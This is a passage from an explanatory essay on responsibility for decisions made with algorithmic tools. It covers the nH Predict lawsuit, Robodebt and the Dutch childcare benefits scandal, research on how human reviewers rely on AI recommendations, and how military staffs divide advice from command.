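Case managers talked to patients and knew that a man could not climb the stairs to his home. Officially, they could approve a longer stay, but those who spoke to Ross and Herman said the company turned down most of their requests for extensions. They were also short of time. The case manager with the 17-day estimate was handling 27 patients and had recently handled 40.

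Physicians had the authority but were further from the patient. UnitedHealth's current figures work out to about sixteen coordinators for each medical director. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California who argued cases with naviHealth's physicians by phone, said they typically had little information at hand, though he often changed their minds.

The executives who set the 1% target had more influence over the outcome than either group, and had no contact with individual patients. Their target turned an estimate of how long similar patients had stayed into a standard for how long new patients should stay. This was an interpretation of the output, and probably the most consequential one in the process, but it was built into a performance measure, and the executives did not sign any of the refusals.

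### What the court has to decide

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and more patients have joined since. They want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits because of nH Predict. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those points. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth promises in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and the judge held that the court could examine whether the company kept that promise.

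The case therefore depends on what it means for a physician to decide, and will not settle whether each refusal was medically right. UnitedHealth kept its promise if the physicians examined each patient's records and reached their own conclusions, even if its targets were unwise. If they only confirmed dates that the tool had produced, their signatures may not be enough to fulfil that promise.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI Review Board knew (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, which the court considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether anyone meant the tool to replace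 physicians' judgement, but not be able to test its accuracy. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the tool contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and review procedures, so the rise can't be attributed to the tool alone.

No court has yet ruled on whether physicians really made the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of the whole class, with the case expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Both dates may slip, because in September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, according to its *Minute Entry*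 (2026). The court also let the company add a defence, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies as the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that limits lawsuits over rates filed with a regulator.

Federal rules have become more explicit, and some states have passed their own insurance laws. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency in charge of Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers can use a predicted length of stay to help make a decision but can't end payment on that basis alone, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first.

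### Robodebt and the fixed rule

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt, which involved no machine learning, to identify overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the fortnightly income they had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

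Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the calculation would wrongly give her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight when she had none, and she would appear to owe money.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that staff had sometimes averaged income before the scheme, but had also contacted employers and looked for better evidence. The automated scheme removed most of that work and left former claimants to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

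Many people could have questioned the calculation, and several did. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that the averaging proposal did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, warned senior managers that it was producing false debts. Starting that year, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a binding ruling, but the government did not appeal or change the scheme. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice for the Department of Social Services that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

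This partly resembles the nH Predict case. The scheme recorded an average in people's files as if it were their actual income, and staff who understood the problem couldn't stop the letters. But anyone with a payslip and a calculator could have found the mistake, so secrecy about the method can't explain what happened. The officials with the authority to stop the scheme had strong reasons not to look closely, because ministers had promised large savings from it.

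### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learning system, though that system caused only part of the harm. From 2013 the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who examined high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

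A high score led to an examination, and officials then decided how to act on the findings. They read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials separately investigated childcare agencies for fraud and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used them. An unbiased model would not have changed that rule or stopped those investigations.

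*Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of a Dutch parliamentary committee, held many parties responsible. Parents had the evidence, but the tax authority often did not tell them which document was missing. In 2017 the authority's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019, which let officials say the law left them no choice. The committee also criticised ministers, and parliament itself, which had passed the law and pressed for tough action against fraud. The government resigned in January 2021.

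The adviser had identified the problem and the court had the authority to correct it, but her memo stayed inside the tax authority. The court saw one appeal at a time and relied on an official interpretation it had endorsed.

### Moral crumple zones and ethics sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which investigators emphasised operator error although a misleading indicator light had contributed to the operators' confusion.

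Lynch was in something like this position when families screamed at her about refusals that she had no power to make. The physicians could be in a similar position, though they had more power. UnitedHealth's defence relies on the physicians being responsible for every refusal. It is fair to hold them responsible if they had the evidence, the time and real freedom to disagree. Otherwise, the defence makes them answerable for targets that executives set. By the same test, the prosecution lawyer who failed to check two invented cases was not in a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked them up.

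Schmitz and Bryson describe a different failure, in which responsibility dissipates and nobody takes the blame. They call an arrangement that allows this an ethics sink. In their account, officials ordinarily follow instructions and give up much of their discretion, and in exchange they carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. This works only if responsibility passes up to someone who answers to elected politicians. If people along the way can attribute a decision to an AI system, responsibility may stop with the system, which cannot explain itself to a minister or be deterred by the threat of dismissal.

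Both failures can happen in the same organisation. Families blamed naviHealth's case managers and did not see the people who had turned an estimate into a target. Robodebt shows that responsibility can also get lost without AI. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law behind it, so each could say the other was responsible.

### Whether learning systems create real gaps

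Matthias traced responsibility gaps to the unpredictability of machines that keep learning. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), concluding that it would be unjust to hold the programmer or the commanding officer responsible for a war crime resulting from such a weapon's autonomous decision. On both accounts, the gap comes from the machine, so better management would not remove it.

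Schmitz and Bryson attribute gaps in responsibility to design choices. They propose that organisations keep lines of human accountability clear and just, make sure staff can verify the systems they work with, and introduce AI only where it does not damage the institution's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public's long-term interests. They also warn that believing these gaps are unavoidable can be self-fulfilling. An official who assumes that AI is bound to be opaque may buy a system that keeps no proper records, although suppliers could have provided one that does.

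Robodebt supports them in one respect. Its rule was fixed and its errors were predictable, yet responsibility was still lost for four years. The Royal Commission later worked out who had known what and, in a sealed chapter of its report, referred some individuals for possible further action. Officials had kept information from the people who needed it, which is not a gap in Matthias's sense. Matthias could accept all of this, however, because he claims that learning machines create gaps, not that only they do.

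The Dutch model comes closer to what he had in mind, but people chose to give it data on nationality, and people wrote and applied the repayment rule. nH Predict is harder to judge because so little about its method is public, not even whether it keeps learning in use. Although nobody could have known exactly when Walter would recover, it was foreseeable that some patients would need longer than the average, and executives set a target that hardly allowed for it.

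None of the three cases therefore demonstrates a gap that only a learning machine could create. They are also weak evidence against such a gap, because these organisations fell far short of giving their staff the knowledge, time, evidence and authority they needed. A fair test would need an organisation that had provided all of these and still suffered a harm that nobody could have anticipated.

The disagreement is clearest in Matthias's example of a system that looks for lung cancer in a hospital with no expert to check its diagnoses. Schmitz and Bryson's rule that staff must be able to verify a system seems to forbid its use there. That would close the responsibility gap, but the hospital might miss cancers that the system would have caught. The hospital could instead use the system and name a person to answer for that choice. She could explain why she accepted the risk and what she did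 to limit it, and a regulator could judge whether she was right. Matthias could still object that she answers only for the decision to use the system, and that nobody is at fault for a particular wrong diagnosis.

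## What human reviewers do with AI recommendations

UnitedHealth says that a physician makes every refusal, and the DWP says that staff will decide every benefit claim its model selects. Both assurances rely on a reviewer, a person who examines the output in an individual case before it takes effect. They protect patients and claimants only if reviewers notice wrong outputs and act on what they notice. Experiments and a few field studies have tested whether reviewers do this, and the results conflict. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in who took part and what they could see besides the recommendation.

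### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and some stress that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the other evidence. Green argues that research provides little evidence that any of these approaches works as intended.

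Much of the argument rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to overlook problems it failed to flag, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the system. In the field, London police supervising live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

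In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of these overrides may have been justified, since judges have to weigh things that a risk score leaves out, but that would not easily explain the racial gap.

The judges' record casts doubt on using the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the system's recommendation, to measure good review. Some official guidance treats near-constant agreement as a sign that no person is really making the decision. Green replies that an agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

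Green also thinks that oversight policies do harm, because they reassure the public about flawed tools and shift blame from agency leaders to front-line staff. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that may never change a sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

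### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find it. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told that an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who were told that a human expert had.

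The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. A manager who checked only how often staff followed the system overall could easily miss this pattern.

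The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence, although this work is sometimes taken to show that officials behave this way. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than the general public even without such a scandal. One experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

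### The child-welfare screeners

The best field evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm's recommendations comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

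A technical fault, discovered some time after the launch, had been feeding wrong values into the model, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but their choice of calls changed. When the correctly calculated score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% of calls before the launch and 71% after it.

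The hotline workers also departed from the score when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. The hotline workers therefore seem to have noticed real signs of need that the displayed score missed.

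The results for scores that were too high are weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label by mistake, so they overrode mistaken labels more often but still followed most of them. Elsewhere on the scale, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the model's proper score, often only slightly. The proper score could itself have been inaccurate for a family. The study is still strong evidence that reviewers do not always defer, because its reviewers were trained staff making real decisions.

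De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why it went well. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the values were correct. naviHealth's physicians, by contrast, worked from files that someone else had assembled. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. It is an open question whether recruits who have always had a score would do as well, and this probably matters for any office that has used a tool for several years.

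Green mentions this study briefly, as an exception. Later researchers have narrowed the disagreement by studying under what conditions reviewers catch errors, and by measuring separately two things that the phrase "catching errors" covers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to a reviewer, it separately measures how well she tells wrong cases from sound ones and how much evidence she wants before she calls a case wrong.

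Suppose the reviewer is checking benefit claims. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong claims that she calls wrong. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct claims that she calls wrong. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Her sensitivity, d', and her criterion, c, are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

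c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

If H is 0.8 and F is 0.1, d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22. A d' of zero would mean she could not tell wrong claims from correct ones. A positive c means she leans towards leaving claims alone rather than calling them wrong, and a negative c means the reverse.

A second reviewer could be exactly as discerning but have a criterion 0.34 lower.

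| | Stricter standard of evidence (c = 0.22) | Looser standard (c = −0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 17% |
| Accuracy on a test in which half the claims are wrong | 85% | 85% |
| Errors found among 50 wrong claims | 40 | 44 |
| False accusations among 950 correct claims | 95 | 165 |

The two reviewers' accuracy would look the same on a test with equal numbers of wrong and correct claims. But on a caseload like the earlier example, where 50 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the second reviewer finds four more errors and wrongly accuses 70 more people. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a balanced set of cases and reports only accuracy would miss this difference.

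### Recommendations that move the threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this size in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance so that 70% were correct.

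The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d', but their criteria differed. Compared with people who had no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who saw a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower for those who also read an explanation. The larger drop with explanations fits studies cited by Green in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations. The group with no recommendation did not differ significantly from the group with no help, though its members took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with a bare recommendation.

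People who knew more about the task were better at judging the puzzles, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were members of the public, so the finding may not extend to a loan officer with twenty years' experience.

Whether the shift is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The baseline criterion was very cautious, at 1.16, so even the group that moved most stayed well on the cautious side of neutral. A push towards flagging more cases might be welcome when reviewers check head scans for bleeding, but it means more false accusations when they look for benefit fraud. In either case, the person who designed the screen helped decide how much evidence is enough, though an organisation that holds the reviewer responsible for interpreting the output presumably thinks the reviewer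 decided that alone.

The puzzles had no consequences for anyone, and a wrong answer took up at most a minute of someone's time. The shift may well go in the same direction in office work, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the same size.

### Professionals with wrong advice

The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

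| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists were still nearly 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Part of each group's gap is the benefit of correct suggestions, because the comparison is not with radiologists working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare advice with unaided work. Correct advice raised the chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably in terms of odds), and wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without advice.

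The radiologists' figures don't translate directly into an error rate for hospitals. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but no real system was used, and hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of scans.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that participants were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The lab's earlier account (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that they largely ignored the advice. Both can be true, because people who pay little attention to advice are unlikely to distinguish good advice from bad. The advice did have some effect, since gender bias was lower with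 the fair system, though it did not disappear.

It may be unreasonable to expect reviewers who see one file at a time to notice bias, because a single biased recommendation can look sensible and the pattern only becomes visible over many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat fairness between groups as something to monitor in combined results over days or weeks. They also point out that reviewers can catch an error only if it is detectable.

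### How much the artificial tasks exaggerate

Many of the experiments that found automation bias used people with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who typically earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used specialists on tasks from their own work. The few studies that did find bias among specialists doing such tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

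On this account, much automation bias occurs because people have no reason to make an effort. The radiologists don't fit this account well, because reading mammograms is their job and the effect was still enormous. One possible explanation is that they had the same image as the supposed AI, whereas the hotline workers had heard a phone call that the tool had no access to. A reviewer with her own source of evidence can check the recommendation against it.

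The type of task is a less reliable guide. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that research on forecasting had mostly examined algorithm aversion, people's tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But the 2025 survey found that most studies showing automation bias also involved forecasting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. A more general statement is hard to justify when the studies disagree this much.

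### Language models at work

Most of these experiments used scores, categories or one-line recommendations. A large language model also gives fluent reasons, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly.

People accept wrong answers from chatbots. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), high-school seniors solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and reading a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce this. A study of teenagers solving puzzles is a poor guide to how often a caseworker would be misled, but the result should probably concern an organisation whose only precaution is a page of guidance.

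The evidence on doctors is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong.

Other trials found that doctors underused good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial based on written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doctors may lose more by disregarding advice from today's stronger models.

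*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of PreA, a chatbot that assisted consultations. To check whether physicians had simply adopted its assessments, the researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which physicians had used it. They did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

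The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. It suggests they didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes. The notes would also look alike if PreA mostly wrote what the physicians would have concluded anyway, or if the physicians barely read it. To find out, researchers would need to know which of PreA's assessments were wrong and what the physicians did in those cases.

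### Reliance that builds up

Reviewers may check AI recommendations less carefully over time. Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. In one line of work, outside advice changed people's decisions, their confidence and their awareness of their own reasoning, and human experts had more influence than algorithms. In later work, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. People who had come to rely on a system were then less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance.

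Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether this matters more or less than, say, a radiologist's inexperience. Benk and Miller's results suggest the same thing, though. Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. Participants who had no help, or who explored the evidence without a recommendation, did not. The change appeared within about half an hour, which is a little surprising.

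If reviewers rely more on a tool after good experience with it, a more accurate tool could leave them less prepared for its remaining errors. A pilot lasting a few weeks would then overstate how well reviewers will perform later.

Spatola also cites an analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to check. This qualifies Green's broader conclusion that explanations don't help. A caseworker can quickly check an explanation that points to a particular payslip, but she will probably skip one that lists the weights of forty variables, because checking it is more work than reading the file.

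### Whether reviewers feel responsible

Organisations also rely on reviewers feeling that a decision is theirs. In the simulated drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants felt this much less when they could select only one action. Based on the reported figures, the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers about their own responsibility, about 21% for how far they felt they had caused the crash, and only 7% for how much they felt they had known.

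Participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, but the number of options did not significantly change how responsible participants thought the developer was. Similarly, an office reviewer whose screen offers little besides "approve" could stop feeling that the decision is hers without thinking that it now belongs to the managers who set up the screen.

The participants were not professional operators, and they had up to seven seconds to choose, so their situation was closer to an emergency than to a benefits review. A caseworker who has an hour and can make phone calls might feel quite differently about a single suggested action. The experiment also can't show whether people who feel more responsible catch more errors, because participants never had the chance to correct an AI mistake.

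## How military staffs divide advice from command

A general who commands fifty thousand soldiers has to act on other people's readings of things she hasn't seen, much like a reviewer with a recommendation and a thin file. Armies deal with this through a staff, a group of officers who collect information, work out what it means, propose what to do and write the orders. Armies have long disagreed about how much responsibility these officers should share. In the older German system, the chief adviser was jointly responsible and could put a disagreement on record. Under an American doctrine from the Second World War, the adviser handed over a finished paper for the commander to sign.

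### From a patrol's report to a signed order

*The Army High Command Before Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of a US Army history, describes what American officers learned about staff work between the world wars. General staff officers informed the commander, helped him reach a decision, turned it into detailed instructions and checked that units were doing what he intended. They usually recommended one line of action. They could decide in his name only when he had told them to, when existing policy settled the matter, or in an emergency. A chief of staff coordinated their work and was the commander's principal adviser.

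The U.S. Army manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists the steps from a new mission to an order. The staff analyses the mission, then develops, analyses and compares several possible courses of action. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order.

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by tomorrow night. A patrol reports twelve armoured vehicles beside the only bridge. The intelligence officer has to judge whether they are guarding the bridge or waiting to cross it. She concludes that they are probably guarding it, and notes that the patrol could see only one bank. The supply officer calculates that a detour to a ford 40 kilometres upstream would leave half a day's fuel in reserve. The operations officer drafts two plans, an attack on the bridge and a crossing at the ford, and the staff tests each against what the enemy might do. The chief of staff recommends the ford.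 The commander agrees but adds a feint at the bridge, and signs the order.

An intelligence officer's judgement that vehicles at a bridge are "probably guarding" it can become the reason for sending a brigade 40 kilometres upstream. If the vehicles are only waiting to cross, the bridge might be free by midnight. The commander can test that judgement by ringing the intelligence officer and asking why she preferred one explanation to the other.

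Under American doctrine, staffs should keep such assessments up to date in running estimates, which track whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the next one is feasible. Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that staffs often present raw data instead, and that estimates should concentrate on conclusions and recommendations, with their risks. NDU Press (2018) argues that the commander's own estimate should be separate from the planning process but has in practice become part of it. These criticisms could both be right, because a commander who receives only data such as vehicle counts has to interpret them herself, and she also needs her own view to compare with the staff's.

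### The chief of staff's right to be heard

*Understanding the Prussian-German General Staff System* (Strategic Studies Institute, 1992), by the German colonel Christian Millotat, traces the German arrangement to the wars against Napoleon. Noblemen commanded Prussian armies, often without proper training, and the reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst wanted educated officers to advise them. His successor, August von Gneisenau, made this advisory role an institutional right.

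In the German staff system, the commander had to listen to his chief of staff before deciding. The chief could offer advice that nobody had asked for, press it, and urge the commander to make up his mind. Only the commander could decide, and the chief then had to carry out the decision loyally. The chief remained answerable for his advice, and from army corps level upwards he shared responsibility for the decision itself. According to the Strategic Studies Institute study, when German officers in NATO pressed their advice on allied commanders, the commanders often took it for insubordination.

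At corps level and above, the chief could also record a disagreement in the war diary, the unit's official log. Westphal (1948), in *Training and Development of German General Staff Officers*, explains that this was for important cases and that the chief still had to carry out the order with full energy, however wrong he thought it. An inquiry could later use the entry to establish what the commander had been told and whether the chief's objection had been a good one.

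Without an entry in the diary, outsiders would have learned very little. Hans von Seeckt, a chief of staff in the First World War, described a commander and his chief as reaching a decision in private and emerging in agreement, so that by evening neither would know who had given in. This unity probably made orders more convincing to their recipients. It also made responsibility hard to assign, as in the problem of many hands, even though only two people were involved.

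### When the right to dissent ended

Ludwig Beck, who led the German army's general staff from 1935, had joint responsibility examined and learned that it was a custom nobody had ever written down. He rejected a proposal to make the commander solely accountable, then resigned in 1938 in protest at Hitler's policy towards Czechoslovakia. His successor, Franz Halder, dropped joint responsibility from the new wartime staff manual of 1939. Halder's rule made the commander alone answerable to the outside world, but still required the staff officer to treat every problem as if the responsibility were his own.

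The Strategic Studies Institute study dates the restriction to 1938. Westphal, a former chief of staff writing from memory a decade later, puts it shortly before the war, probably in early 1939. Both dates can be right if Halder made the change after taking over in 1938 and the manual put it into effect the following year.

His reasons for making it are less clear. Millotat considers the reform reasonable, because by then most senior commanders had general staff training and no longer needed a professional to share their responsibility. There was also political pressure. General Alfred Jodl, later head of operations for the German armed forces, wanted to abolish the jointly responsible adviser because he thought a leader's authority should be undivided in wartime. Westphal did not know whether the initiative came from Hitler.

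Westphal thought that chiefs of staff should have kept the right, at least in army groups and independent theatres of war, to restrain headstrong commanders. He had held such posts himself, so he was not a neutral judge. But he wanted chiefs to save it for decisive questions, because frequent use would weaken it. The same applies in civilian offices, where managers will soon stop reading notes of doubt if caseworkers attach one to every file.

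### How powerful the chiefs were

During the First World War, German chiefs of staff gained authority well beyond giving advice. The high command increasingly dealt directly with them and held them, rather than their commanders, to account for mistakes. It replaced five of General Karl von Einem's chiefs of staff between 1914 and 1918 and, by Einem's account, never consulted him beforehand. Millotat writes that chiefs of staff in fact commanded the armies that princes nominally led. At the top, many historians have described Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg as the front man for his deputy, Erich Ludendorff.

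*A transitory phenomenon*, an article on German commanders and their chiefs of staff from 1866 to 1918, argues that historians have wrongly treated this one partnership as typical of the whole army, and that commanders, including royal ones, had far more influence than their chiefs. In this account, the chiefs' power came partly from poor battlefield communications, and better radio helped to reduce it. If so, the right that Halder's manual removed already mattered less than its reputation suggests.

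Historians agree that the adviser had a special position, but they disagree about who usually prevailed. Einem's experience doesn't settle the question, because he could still have made most of the decisions even though the high command blamed his chiefs of staff. Historians also have little evidence to use when commanders and their chiefs of staff concealed their disagreements. A company trying to find out years later whether a manager or an AI system really made a decision will have the same difficulty, unless someone recorded the manager's view before she saw the system's output.

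### Completed staff work

Under US Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) wrote that a staff officer should study a problem, settle every detail without consulting the commander, and present "a single proposed action" that the commander only has to approve or reject. Usually the result is one document, ready for signature and "without accompanying comment". Before submitting it, the officer should ask whether he would sign it himself and stake his professional reputation on it.

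Several people have been credited with this memorandum, including President Truman and General Douglas MacArthur's staff. The best-documented rival is Brigadier G.E.R. Smith, a Canadian supply officer who issued a nearly identical text, *Completed Staff Work* (Smith, 1943), to his staff on 9 August 1943. But the American text had reportedly appeared in the *Army and Navy Journal* on 29 January 1942, with Colonel Archer Lerch as its author. Smith's version also lacks a few words in the middle of a paragraph, leaving a sentence that makes little sense. This looks like a copying error, though a later transcriber could have made it.

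Lerch is therefore the most likely author, but his name comes from a credit on a modern reprint. The archive record of *Memorandum for the Chief of Staff, War Department* (Guillon and Lerch, 1942) confirms only that he was deputy to the Provost Marshal General, the head of the army's military police, that spring.

How far to apply the doctrine depends a little on where it came from. Lerch worked in a police headquarters and Smith in supply and transport, where staff typically drafted letters or policies for someone else to issue. But under the army's staff manual, officers planning a battle compare several courses of action before the commander chooses one. Completed staff work was only ever part of the American system, although civilian managers have often borrowed it as if it were the whole.

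### What a finished paper leaves out

If the brigade's staff followed Lerch exactly, the commander would receive only an order to cross at the ford, with the route, timings and fuel plan. It would not mention that the vehicles might have been waiting to cross, or that the patrol saw only one bank. She could spot an impossible timing, but she couldn't weigh an explanation she didn't know existed. Lerch expected a chief who wanted an explanation to ask for one, but that works only if something in the order makes her suspicious.

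Lerch argued that the chief could rely on the officer instead of repeating the work, because the officer had studied the problem and risked his reputation on the result. A finished paper was also some evidence of effort, because for most of the twentieth century nobody could write a detailed, coherent order without thinking about the problem for some time.

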